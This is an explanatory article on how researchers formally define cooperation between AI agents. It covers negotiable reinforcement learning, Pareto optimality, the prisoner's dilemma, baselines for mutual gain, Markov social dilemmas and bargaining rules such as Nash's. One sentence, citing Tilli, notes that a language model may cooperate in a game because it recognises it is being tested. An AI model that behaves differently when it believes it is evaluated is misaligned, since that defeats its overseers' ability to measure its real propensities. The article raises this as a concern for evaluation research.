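# Formal definitions of cooperation between AI agents, and negotiable reinforcement learning

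## Agents, principals and games

Cooperation between AI agents is studied in artificial intelligence and in game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes cooperation as agents seeking ways to improve their joint welfare. Building or testing a cooperative machine requires a more exact definition, and researchers have offered several, which sometimes disagree about the same case. One line of work, negotiable reinforcement learning, concerns a single machine whose owners want different things and believe different things about the world. (Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial, error and numerical reward.) Most other work concerns machines that belong to different owners and have to deal with one another.

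Two principals can share one agent or each use their own. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, imagines a couple, Alice and Bob, who buy a domestic robot, and asks how it should compromise when their commands conflict. They can agree in advance on one rule for the robot and keep to it. If they cannot agree, each can buy a separate robot, which may lead to what Critch calls "domestic disputes between domestic robots". States face the same choice with more at stake. Two countries that cannot agree on how a shared AI system would treat them may race to build rival military systems, with less time to check that either is safe. Critch argues that joint ownership has to attract every party, because otherwise they will fall back on separate machines.

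AI agents with different owners already bargain with one another. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a December 2025 experiment in which Claude models interviewed the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then posted offers and haggled on their behalf, with a budget of 100 dollars per employee. The agents made 186 deals, for goods ranging from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls.

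Several owners can share one agent or each have their own, and the mathematics differs between the two designs. Owners who share an agent must choose a single rule for it, and once they have done so, they face no opponent within the arrangement. An owner of a separate agent controls only that agent, and how well it does depends on the agents the other owners have deployed.

A **principal** is a person, firm or state on whose behalf an agent acts. Alice and Bob are principals, and the robot is their agent. Dafoe and colleagues separate the "vertical" problem of getting a machine to do what its one principal intends from the "horizontal" problem of several principals whose preferences all count. They treat the horizontal problem as central to cooperative AI and take the agents' preferences as given. That is a large assumption, since nobody can yet reliably align a machine's preferences with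 its principal's. But solving the vertical problem would not solve the horizontal one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents serving their own principals perfectly can still conflict if the principals' interests diverge.

### One agent in a world it sees only in part

A **policy** is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, for every possible history of its observations and past actions. For example, part of a policy might be "If the hall sensor has been quiet for ten minutes, vacuum with probability 0.9; otherwise wait."

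**Reward** is a number that an agent receives at each step, such as one point for every evening on which the kitchen is clean. **Utility** is a number that a principal assigns to a whole sequence of events. Utility is often, but not always, the sum of the rewards. Suppose Alice values a week at 10 if the kitchen is never dirty two evenings in a row, and at 0 otherwise. No scheme of nightly points adds up to that utility, because the effect of a dirty kitchen on Tuesday depends on whether it was also dirty on Monday. For this reason, Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, define utility over entire sequences of states.

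The standard model of a single agent under uncertainty is the **partially observable Markov decision process**, or POMDP. In Critch and Russell's version it has seven parts, which a robot's search for lost keys can illustrate:

- the possible states of the world (the keys are in the kitchen, or in the bedroom);
- the actions open to the agent (search one room, search the other, scan again);
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action;
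- the observations the agent may receive (the scanner reports "kitchen" or "bedroom");
- the probability of each observation in each state;
- the utility of each sequence of states;
- the number of time steps.

The agent never sees the state directly, so it has to work from probabilities. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example in which an object is equally likely to be in either of two rooms, and a sensor reports the correct room 85% of the time. One report of "left" raises the probability of the left room to 0.85. A second raises it to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. The agent needs to keep only these probabilities, not the individual readings.

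A robot with two owners has two POMDPs, one for each owner. Critch and Russell require both to have the same actions, observations and number of steps, so that any policy for one is also a policy for the other. Everything else may differ. Alice may think the keys are probably in the kitchen while Bob thinks the bedroom is more likely, and they may trust the scanner to different degrees. Each policy π therefore has two scores, Alice's expected utility E₁(π) and Bob's expected utility E₂(π), each computed with that owner's beliefs.

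A policy is **Pareto-optimal** if every alternative that raises one principal's score lowers another's. A robot's policy is not Pareto-optimal if the robot stands idle for an hour when it could have mended Bob's bicycle without making Alice worse off. In symbols, π is Pareto-optimal when, for every other policy π′ and every principal j, Eⱼ(π′) > Eⱼ(π) implies that Eₖ(π′) < Eₖ(π) for some other principal k. Critch's earlier paper uses a slightly weaker condition, which excludes a policy only if some alternative is strictly better for both principals. If one policy gives the principals scores of (3, 0) and another gives them (3, 1), the second rules out the first under the stricter condition, which is the usual meaning of Pareto-optimal, but not under the weaker one.

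### Several agents at once

When the robots are separate, the model needs more than one decision-maker. In a **Markov game**, also called a stochastic game, several agents act at the same time in a shared, changing state, and each receives its own reward. *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, describes people who fish from one lake to feed their families. In a Markov game model of this example, the state is the stock of fish, an action is the size of a day's catch, the reward is the food it brings home, and tomorrow's stock depends on everyone's catch today. A Markov game with only one agent is an ordinary decision process, and one with only one state is the same game played repeatedly.

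If the agents keep learning after their principals deploy them, there is a second game, between the principals. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché (2020) call the Markov game between the agents the base game and the game between the principals the learning game. A principal's move in the learning game is the learning algorithm they deploy. Alice chooses how her robot will learn rather than its individual actions, and Bob makes the same kind of choice without waiting for hers.

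A **Nash equilibrium** is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Two robots that meet in a corridor are in equilibrium if both keep left, because if only one switched to the right, it would walk into the other. Both keeping right is also an equilibrium, so a game can have more than one. An equilibrium also need not be good for any of the players.

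### The prisoner's dilemma

Each robot has one free hour. An hour of errands is worth 3 to the robot's owner and nothing to the other owner. An hour of cleaning the shared kitchen is worth 2 to each owner. If both robots clean, each owner gets 4; if both run errands, each gets 3; if only one cleans, its owner gets 2 and the other gets 5. Subtracting 2 from every payoff changes nobody's preferences and gives the standard **prisoner's dilemma**, with cleaning as cooperation and errands as defection. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

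| | Bob's robot cooperates | Bob's robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's robot cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Alice's robot defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob's robot cooperates, Alice gets 2 if her robot cooperates and 3 if it defects. If Bob's robot defects, she gets 0 if her robot cooperates and 1 if it defects. Defection strictly dominates cooperation because it is better for her by 1 either way, so she doesn't need to predict what Bob's robot will do. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for Bob, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. It gives each owner 1, but both would prefer the 2 they would each get from mutual cooperation.

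The trouble arises because a robot that works for one owner ignores the value it creates for the other. An hour in the kitchen creates 4 units of value and an hour of errands only 3, but half of the kitchen's value goes to the other owner, so the robot counts only 2. The particular numbers matter little. Clifton and Riché subtract 3 from every entry in this table, and other authors widen the gaps, but the order of the payoffs stays the same.

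Two robots in one flat meet every day, and this repetition can sustain cooperation. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe the "grim trigger" strategy, in which a player cooperates until anyone defects, then defects forever. Suppose a payoff tomorrow counts for a fraction γ of the same payoff today. With the payoffs above, steady cooperation against grim trigger is worth 2/(1 − γ), while defection is worth 3 today and 1 on every later day, or 3 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is therefore at least as good when γ is one half or more. But permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, as are many other outcomes, so repetition does not guarantee cooperation. Some games also happen only once, and Conitzer and Oesterheld give nuclear war as an example.

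### Why a shared reward is the easy case

If both robots instead receive the same reward, the sum of the two owners' payoffs, the four cells become 4, 3, 3 and 2. Cleaning is then best whatever the other robot does, so the dilemma disappears. Agents that share a reward function cannot be in conflict, because they rank all outcomes the same way.

Agents that share the same payoff can still fail to coordinate. Two robots carrying a table towards a pair of doors may not care which door they use, but they fail if they choose different ones. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which two agents choose among three actions. They each get 10 if both choose the first action, 6 if both choose the second and 4 if both choose the third. They each get −20 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 0 for any mismatch that involves the third. A central controller would have both choose the first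 action and get 10. An agent that learns independently while its partner still picks actions at random finds that the first action averages −3.33, the second −4.67 and the third 1.33. Both agents therefore settle on the third action and get only 4.

This is a coordination problem. Hammond and colleagues use "miscoordination" for cases where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and "conflict" for failures between agents whose goals differ. Better communication or a shared convention can solve a coordination problem, since no agent has a reason to break the convention. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, a robot that announces "I will clean" still gains just as much by running errands.

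Agents with nearly the same goal can still end up in a conflict that leaves them all worse off, as an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld shows. Two agents provide a service together. Each picks a quality level from 0 to 7, and the quality of the service, which is what their designers care about, is the lower of the two levels. An agent's payoff is that quality plus a small bonus, which is 4 for whichever agent picked the lower level, or 2 each if they tie. If both pick 7, both get 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, the other then does better by dropping to 5, and so on down. The only equilibrium is for both to pick 0, where each gets 2, even though no payoff in the game differs from the quality of the service by more than 4.

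### Mixed motives

Most situations lie between a shared reward and outright opposition. Game theorists call them **mixed-motive** because the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Examples include buyers and sellers at a market, and two friends who want to meet but prefer slightly different places. Dafoe and colleagues point to a catalogue of the 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes. The overwhelming majority of these games contain some common interest.

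A definition of cooperation is hardly needed when agents share a reward, since cooperating then means making that reward large, or when their interests are purely opposed, since there is no joint gain to find. Between these extremes, the obvious candidate definitions give answers that few people would accept. Nash equilibrium selects mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Pareto optimality excludes mutual defection but admits the other three outcomes, including the two in which one robot cleans and the other takes advantage of it. Singling out (2, 2) requires a further rule for combining the owners' payoffs, called a welfare function, and the owners may not agree on which one to use.

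One reason not to build agents that simply put the common good first is that their owners might not use them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, another unit of the course, asks readers to imagine choosing their own assistant, and suggests that most people and companies would want one that negotiates good deals for them and protects their interests. If only a self-sacrificing agent could meet a definition of cooperation, few principals would choose an agent that met it to negotiate for them.

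### An outcome, an action or an agent

Some of the disagreement is about what the word "cooperative" describes. It may describe an outcome, such as the (2, 2) cell, in which both owners do better than they would under mutual defection. It may describe an action, such as Alice's robot cleaning the kitchen, which is cooperative even if Bob's robot is out on errands and the outcome is (0, 3). Or it may describe an agent, based on its behaviour across many situations and partners. A robot that stops cleaning once the other has stopped is now defecting, but many people would still call it the more cooperative of the two.

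Inferring one of these from another is risky. Two robots that clean only because neither has worked out that it would do better by running errands have reached the cooperative outcome, but they may abandon it after the next upgrade. In the Cooperative AI Foundation essay *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli raises a similar worry about language models that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. A model may cooperate because it is poor at pursuing goals, because the game appeared in its training data, or because it recognises that it is being tested. Tilli would rather study an agent's separate properties, including its capabilities (what it is able to do) and propensities (what it tends to do).

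There is no agreed formula for such an agent yet. The foundation's course describes a formal definition as "tricky" and an ongoing area of research. It includes an exercise in which students write their own definition, with a warning that this is meant to be hard.

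## Cooperation as mutual gain

The most common definition of cooperation is based on how the parties benefit. Dafoe and colleagues want AI research to help people and machines improve their joint welfare, a problem they consider "relatively well defined" for any given situation and set of agents. *Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes cooperation as intelligent actors jointly improving their well-being. Improving joint welfare can mean that every party ends up better off, that no further mutual gain is possible, or that the sum of the parties' payoffs is as large as possible.

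Let uᵢ(a) be the payoff of principal i in outcome a, and let bᵢ be the same principal's payoff in some baseline. The three readings are then:

- **Gain over a baseline:** uᵢ(a) > bᵢ for every i.
- **Pareto optimality:** no available outcome gives some principal more than a does without giving another less.
- **Maximum total welfare:** no available outcome has a larger sum u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ.

Only the last two readings are nested. An outcome with the largest total is always Pareto-optimal, because any Pareto improvement would increase the total. Neither property guarantees that everyone gains over the baseline.

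Suppose Alice's and Bob's robots both have Saturday free. By default, each does its own owner's chores, which is worth 2 to that owner. They could instead mend the leaking roof together, in a hurry or with care. Or both could work for one owner, in Bob's garden or Alice's shop.

| Saturday's work | Alice | Bob | Total | Both gain over chores? | Pareto-optimal? | Largest total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
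| Own chores | 2 | 2 | 4 | no | no | no |
| Roof, in a hurry | 4 | 4 | 8 | yes | no | no |
| Roof, with care | 5 | 5 | 10 | yes | yes | no |
| Bob's garden | 0 | 9 | 9 | no | yes | no |
| Alice's shop | 12 | 0 | 12 | no | yes | yes |

The day in Bob's garden gives everything to one player, yet it is Pareto-optimal, because any other plan would leave Bob with less. Sending both robots to the shop triples the total but leaves Bob worse off than if they had done their chores. No plan in the table passes all three tests. If Alice could pay Bob 5 out of her 12, the resulting (7, 5) would pass them all, though Alice and Bob would still have to agree on the size of the payment.

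The total also depends on the units in which each owner's utility is measured. Doubling every number in Bob's column doesn't change his preferences, or which plans offer mutual gain or are Pareto optimal. But the garden's total becomes 18 while the shop's stays at 12, so the plan with the highest total switches from Alice's shop to Bob's garden. Adding up payoffs therefore requires a reason to think that a point means the same for both owners. Measuring payoffs in money sometimes provides one. With a shared reward the problem disappears, because Pareto optimality and maximum welfare then pick out the same outcomes, as Garrido-Merchán points out.

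If every Pareto-optimal outcome counted as cooperation, every chess game would be a cooperative success, because one player's gain is always the other's loss. Hammond and colleagues avoid this by confining their definition to mixed-motive settings, where they call any outcome that is not Pareto-optimal a conflict. This definition includes emptied fisheries as well as wars and lawsuits, but not one-sided defection in the prisoner's dilemma, because that outcome is Pareto-optimal.

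*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defends Pareto optimality because it is a weak requirement. It proposes that learning algorithms should converge to a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium in any game that has one, so that the agents at least don't miss "easy wins" that would benefit both. Requiring convergence to the equilibrium with the highest welfare would be stricter, and harder to satisfy if the agents have different ideas of fairness. The same work also claims that no learner can achieve Pareto optimality against an opponent that always defects. This is not quite right in the prisoner's dilemma, where a learner that always cooperates does achieve it, but gets a payoff of 0 for its owner. A definition meant to exclude such exploitation must specify what each party is entitled to expect.

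### The baseline problem

Mutual gain can be defined relative to a baseline, and there are several candidate baselines. Suppose two firms fish the same lake, and each has an AI agent that runs its boats. On any day an agent can fish lightly, fish heavily, or cut the other firm's nets. Each cell of the payoff table lists Firm A's payoff first.

| | B fishes lightly | B fishes heavily | B cuts nets |
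|---|---|---|---|
| **A fishes lightly** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 | 0, 0 |
| **A fishes heavily** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 | 1, 0 |
| **A cuts nets** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each firm does best by fishing heavily, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to fish heavily, which gives each 4. If one firm cuts the other's nets to harm it, the other can still get 1 by fishing heavily, so 1 is the worst that either firm can force on the other. Suppose also that each firm owns a pond where it could fish alone and get 3 a day, and that A currently fishes heavily while B fishes lightly out of habit, so A gets 8 and B gets 2.

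Each of these facts supplies a baseline. The table shows which outcomes then count as a gain for both firms.

| Baseline | Payoffs | Both fish lightly (6, 6) | Both fish heavily (4, 4) | A heavily, B lightly (8, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 8, 2 | no | no | no |
| Nash equilibrium | 4, 4 | yes | no | no |
| No interaction | 3, 3 | yes | yes | no |
| Worst the other can force | 1, 1 | yes | yes | yes |

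The **status quo** is the easiest baseline to observe because it requires only the firms' accounts, not a theory of how they would behave. But if both firms agreed to fish lightly, A would lose 2 a day, so the agreement would not count as cooperation, even though most people would readily call it the cooperative outcome. More generally, when one party already profits from another's restraint, an agreement that leaves that party worse off does not count as cooperation under this baseline.

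A **Nash equilibrium** is a common choice of baseline in work on AI agents. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde starts from outcomes that every player strictly prefers to some Nash equilibrium, and asks which rule changes would make them stable. To compare games with different payoffs, Tewolde sets the score for universal defection at 0 and for the cooperative outcome at 1. Six language models that played one another without such rule changes averaged 0.072. On a scale of this kind, two fishing agents that each earned 5 a day would score 0.5.

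This baseline is ambiguous in the many games that have several equilibria. In one version of the game of chicken, each player gets 3 if both give way and 0 if neither does. If only one gives way, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. Whether both giving way counts as a mutual gain depends on which equilibrium is the baseline. In two of the equilibria, one player always gives way and the other never does, so the payoffs are (1, 4) or (4, 1). Compared with either, (3, 3) leaves one player worse off. In a third equilibrium, each player tosses a coin to decide whether to give way and gets 2 on average, so (3, 3) is a gain for both.

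Some games can be compared without knowing which equilibrium the players would reach. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) describes someone who can decide whether Alice and Bob play chicken or a trivial game in which each receives 5 dollars. Switching from one game to another is a **safe Pareto improvement** if whatever outcome the first would have had corresponds to an outcome of the second that is at least as good for both players. This method requires assumptions about how play in one game relates to play in another. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) gives the general form of such an assumption: if playing game G would result in a, then playing G′ would result in a′ or a″.

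When the agents are computer programs, the baseline can be whatever their default programs would have done. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) considers a rule f that turns any set of programs p into another set f(p). The rule is a safe Pareto improvement if U(f(p)) ≥ U(p) for every player and every p, with a strict gain for some player in at least one case. One way to build such a rule is "renegotiation", in which the programs compute what their defaults would have done and, if the result is inefficient, replace it with something better for everyone. In the fishing game, renegotiating programs could turn heavy fishing by both into light fishing by both. They would leave (8, 2) alone, because any change would make A worse off. Renegotiation therefore has the same bias as the status quo, in that it never takes an advantage away from a party whose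 default program would have secured one.

**No interaction** works well as a baseline for trade between strangers, who could each have chosen not to trade. In the fishing game, it has the strange consequence that two firms overfishing the lake count as cooperating, because each still does better than it would fishing in a pond. It is also hard to say what no interaction would mean for drivers on the same road or states that share an atmosphere.

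**The worst that others can force on a player** has a precise value in every finite game. As Conitzer and Oesterheld explain, folk theorems generally show that equilibria of a repeated game can sustain any feasible payoffs that leave each player above this value. So if the two fishing agents are patient enough, there can be an equilibrium in which A takes 8 and leaves B with 2 every day, because B would get even less if A started cutting nets. A player who gains relative to this value may therefore only be avoiding a harm that others threaten.

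None of the four baselines gives sensible results in every game. The Nash equilibrium works best in this game but poorly in chicken. A claim that two agents have cooperated to mutual benefit is therefore incomplete without a stated baseline.

### Social dilemmas

In the prisoner's dilemma, the two actions are labeled "cooperate" and "defect", and mutual defection is the obvious baseline. In a Markov game, a robot's individual actions, such as turning left, have no such labels, so researchers who want to apply the idea there have to label whole policies instead.

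Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, define a **Markov social dilemma** as a Markov game together with two sets of policies that have no member in common, one said to implement cooperation and the other defection. Let c be a policy from the cooperative set, d one from the defecting set, and π₋ᵢ the policies of everyone except agent i. Rᵢ is agent i's expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, and U is the sum of all the agents' Rᵢ. The game has to meet three conditions:

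1. The total is higher if an agent cooperates: U(c, π₋ᵢ) > U(d, π₋ᵢ) for every i.
2. Each agent is sometimes better off defecting: for every i there is some π₋ᵢ for which Rᵢ(d, π₋ᵢ) > Rᵢ(c, π₋ᵢ).
3. Everyone prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection: Rᵢ(c, c, …, c) > Rᵢ(d, d, …, d) for every i.

The definition thus combines two readings of joint welfare. It requires cooperation to raise total welfare, and it requires universal cooperation to leave everyone better off than universal defection. The fishing game qualifies if "cooperate" means fishing lightly, "defect" means fishing heavily, and net-cutting is left out. A firm's switch to light fishing raises the total from 10 to 12 if the other firm fishes lightly and from 8 to 10 if it fishes heavily. Each firm always gets more by fishing heavily, but each gets 6 if both fish lightly and only 4 if both fish heavily. If a firm that fished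 heavily while the other fished lightly got 11 instead of 8, the total would be 13, compared with 12 when both fish lightly. The game would then no longer count as a social dilemma, although each firm would still gain by fishing heavily and both would still be worse off if both did so than if both fished lightly.

Willis and colleagues tested three environments from Melting Pot, a suite of games for groups of learning agents. They ran each game with every possible mix of cooperators and defectors and averaged the rewards over 225 episodes. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that regrow more slowly as a patch empties and never regrow once it is bare. The defecting policies typically took the last apple, while the cooperative ones held back. Each extra cooperator raised the total reward, but each agent always earned more by defecting, so the game qualified as a social dilemma. Clean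 Up, in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, also qualified.

Externality Mushrooms, which looked like the same kind of problem, did not meet all the conditions. In this game, five agents choose among mushrooms that reward the eater alone, everyone equally, or everyone except the eater. Total reward was highest when one of the five defected, which violates the first condition. Eating a mushroom also makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that cares only about itself does well in the long run by eating the kind that rewards everyone. The game therefore apparently lacks most of the conflict between private and common interest that its designers intended.

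All three results depend on which agents Willis and colleagues labelled as cooperators and defectors. In Commons Harvest and Clean Up, the defectors were trained only on their own reward, and the cooperators were trained to share part of their reward with the others, in a proportion set by the paper's "self-interest level". In Externality Mushrooms, the cooperators had learned in gradually growing groups, while the defectors had trained without that preparation and had mostly failed to discover the long-run value of the shared mushrooms. A different pair of policies might have produced a different result. The definition can be used to reject a bad labelling, as in Externality Mushrooms, but not to find a good one, so researchers have to decide what cooperation looks like in a game before they can apply the three conditions.

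### How the labels began

The practice goes back to *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), which starts from the standard test for whether a two-player payoff table is a social dilemma. R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T (the "temptation" payoff) for defecting against a cooperator, and S (the "sucker" payoff) for cooperating with a defector. The table is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if T > R, so that a player may defect out of greed, or P > S, so that a player may defect out of fear, or both.

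This test and the later one can give different results. Suppose a stag is worth 4 to each of two hunters but takes both to catch, while a hare is worth 2 and takes only one. Then R is 4, P and T are 2, and S is 0, so the inequalities hold and fear is the motive for defecting. But the game fails the first condition of Willis and colleagues, which requires that cooperation always raise total welfare. If one hunter goes after a hare, the other lowers the total from 4 to 2 by waiting for the stag.

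To apply the inequalities to a Markov game, Leibo and colleagues needed cooperative and defecting policies. They argued that cooperativeness is a property of policies and usually a matter of degree, so they classified policies using a measure α of behaviour, such as aggressiveness, and two thresholds. Policies with α below the lower threshold cooperate, those above the higher one defect, and those in between have no label.

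In their first game, Gathering, two players collect apples for 1 point each. Either can fire a beam, and a player hit twice drops out for a while. Removing the rival earns no points, but it leaves all the apples to the shooter during that time. The measure of aggressiveness was how often an agent fired while both players were in the game. After 40 million training steps, agents fired more often when apples were scarce or when a removed player stayed out for a long time.

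To fill in the payoff table, the researchers sorted policies by the environment that produced them. They classed policies from rich environments with short removals as cooperative and policies from poor environments with long removals as defecting. They then paired policies from the two sets and averaged the rewards from play to estimate R, P, S and T. Most of the tables that met the inequalities were prisoner's dilemmas. They did the same for Wolfpack, in which two wolves hunt one prey and earn more if both are close by at the capture. The cooperative policies in Wolfpack came from environments with a large bonus for hunting together or a wide capture radius, and the tables included prisoner's dilemma, chicken and stag hunt.

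Agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, a difference that a payoff table would not show. In Gathering, defecting is harder to learn than cooperating, since aiming a beam at a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples. In Wolfpack, cooperating is harder, since hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards also defected more readily in both games, whereas patience sustains cooperation under grim trigger. In Gathering, the likely reason is that the benefit of knocking out a rival comes only later.

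Beam use is still a rough measure of defection. An agent that fires only at rivals who fired first would look aggressive among agents that fire often, though many people would say it was defending a cooperative arrangement. A fast agent that never fires but reaches every apple first would look fully cooperative.

### Mutual benefit by luck

An outcome can benefit everyone without any agent intending it to. Suppose Alice's robot keeps the stairs clear because it needs them to reach the laundry, and Bob's robot keeps the hall lit so its camera works. Both owners gain from both habits. Under the mutual-gain definition, the robots are cooperating, even though each would behave the same way if the other robot's owner moved out.

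Biologists also distinguish cooperation from incidental benefit. West and Griffin (2024), in *Microbial Primer*, count a trait as cooperation only if it benefits another individual and natural selection favours it at least partly because of that benefit. They give the example of elephant dung, which feeds beetles and gives them somewhere to breed, though elephants don't produce it in order to cooperate with beetles. *Connecting and integrating cooperation within and between species* mentions many definitions, including one that requires individuals to act to achieve a shared goal. Producing dung doesn't meet that definition either.

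A defender of outcome definitions can answer that designers often care about results, with good reason. For instance, the rule changes that Tewolde studies are meant to work on agents that don't care about one another. If a platform's rules leave every user better off, the users may not mind that their agents were selfish.

The defender can also stop judging single outcomes. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* sets the field the goal of agents that achieve high joint welfare "across a wide range of settings", and the Cooperative AI Foundation describes cooperative capabilities in a similar way. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) turns the idea into a formula. It takes as its standard the Pareto-optimal equilibrium that is worst for the agent's partner, and adds up, round by round, how far the partner's payoff falls short of it:

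regret = Σₜ [partner's payoff in that equilibrium − partner's actual payoff in round t]

If the standard is 4 per round and the partner gets 1 in each of the first two rounds and 4 in every later round, the regret is 6. The agent's task is to keep the expected regret low over many possible partners with different preferences, so one lucky encounter has little effect on the result.

Averaging helps only if the settings vary. Two agents that choose between light and heavy fishing by tossing coins average (6 + 2 + 8 + 4)/4 = 5 a day each. That beats the equilibrium payoff of 4 however long they play, so in this game alone they would count as cooperators. They do much worse in other games. In a stag hunt that pays 4 each for joint hunting, 1 each if both defect, and 3 to the defector and 0 to the other if only one defects, coin-tossers average 2, half of what joint hunting pays.

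Even a wide range of settings won't expose a by-product that is always useful, such as elephant dung, which feeds beetles wherever elephants and beetles live together. To tell a by-product from cooperation, an experimenter has to change the partner and see whether the behaviour changes too. According to *Evidence for socially influenced and potentially actively coordinated cooperation by bumblebees*, researchers do this with animals that must pull two ropes together for food. They check whether an animal pulls more when its partner is present, or waits for a partner who is late. The same test would work on Alice's robot. If Bob moves out and the robot goes on clearing the stairs exactly as before, his benefit was a by-product. But anyone who accepts this test no longer defines cooperation by outcomes alone, because the stairs were just as clear, and Bob just as well off, while he lived there,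 whatever the test shows.

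## Choosing among outcomes that benefit everyone

Even when the parties accept the same baseline, several outcomes may improve on it, and the parties may disagree about which is best. Suppose Alice and Bob want to go to a concert together, and each has a robot that buys its owner's ticket. They can hear Bach at one hall or Stravinsky at another. Alice prefers Bach, Bob prefers Stravinsky, and neither enjoys a concert alone.

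| | Bob's robot buys Bach | Bob's robot buys Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's robot buys Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice's robot buys Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, also called Battle of the Sexes. Going to Bach together and going to Stravinsky together are both Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria, and both are better for everyone than going separately. Telling the robots to "cooperate" therefore doesn't tell them which ticket to buy. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call a game a **bargaining problem** if it has several Pareto-optimal equilibria and the principals' preferences over them conflict. They point out that research on learning agents has mostly used games with a single cooperative outcome that everyone can agree on.

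### Bargaining over policies

Suppose Alice and Bob can talk before they program their robots. Each pair of policies gives Alice one expected payoff and Bob another, so by choosing policies they choose a point from the set of achievable payoff pairs. If the robots' choices are fixed in advance, the only points are (4, 1), (2, 2) and (0, 0). But the owners can also agree on a coin toss that both robots will see, with Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails. If the coin lands heads with probability p, the expected payoffs are (2 + 2p, 2 − p). A fair coin gives (3, 1.5), and varying p gives every point on the line segment between (2, 2) and (4, 1).

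Random mixing works the same way for any two achievable points, so the set is **convex**, which means it contains the whole line between any two of its points. Critch and Russell likewise assume that a jointly owned agent may pick one of several policies at random at the start and then follow it throughout. The robots have to share one coin, because if each tossed its own fair coin, they would buy different tickets half the time and the average would fall to (1.5, 0.75).

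The **disagreement point**, written (d₁, d₂), is the pair of payoffs the parties receive if they reach no agreement. Here it is (0, 0). For two owners who might share a robot, it could be what each would get from a robot of their own. Kıbrıs (2008) notes in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that an agreement needs everyone's consent, but any party can cause disagreement alone. A party therefore has no reason to accept less than its disagreement payoff.

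### Four rules

A bargaining rule selects an agreement from any such set. Let u₁ and u₂ be the parties' payoffs. Let a₁ and a₂ be the most each party could get from an agreement that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement would.

- The **Nash** rule maximises the product of the gains, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).
- The **Kalai-Smorodinsky** rule selects the Pareto-optimal point at which each party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain: (u₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂).
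- The **egalitarian** rule maximises the smaller of the two gains, u₁ − d₁ and u₂ − d₂.
- The **utilitarian** rule maximises the sum u₁ + u₂.

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, illustrates the product rule with two men, Bill and Jack, who have nine objects to barter. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4. The total would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56.

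In the concert game, every Pareto-optimal agreement has the form (2 + 2p, 2 − p), where p is the probability of Bach, so each rule only has to determine p.

- The utilitarian total is 4 + p. It is largest at p = 1, which gives **(4, 1)**.
- Bob's gain, 2 − p, is never larger than Alice's, so the egalitarian rule makes it as large as possible. That means p = 0, which gives **(2, 2)**.
- The Nash product is (2 + 2p)(2 − p) = 4 + 2p − 2p². It is largest at p = ½, which gives **(3, 1.5)** and a product of 4.5. Either concert for certain has a product of only 4.
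- The most Alice could get is 4 and the most Bob could get is 2. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule therefore requires (2 + 2p)/4 = (2 − p)/2, so p is again ½, and each gets 75% of their best possible payoff.

All these agreements leave both owners better off than disagreement. But if Alice's robot follows the utilitarian rule and Bob's follows the egalitarian rule, the robots buy different tickets and both owners get 0. Stastny and colleagues call this clash of principles **normative disagreement** and have produced it in experiments with trained agents.

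### The axioms

Nash's method was to list properties, or axioms, that a reasonable rule should have and then prove that only one rule has them all. In Kıbrıs's terms, the four axioms are:

- **Pareto optimality:** the rule always selects a Pareto-optimal agreement.
- **Symmetry:** if swapping the parties changes nothing about the problem, they get equal payoffs.
- **Scale invariance:** multiplying one party's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change which agreement the rule selects.
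- **Contraction independence:** if some agreements become unavailable but the selected one remains, the rule still selects it. Many writers call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.

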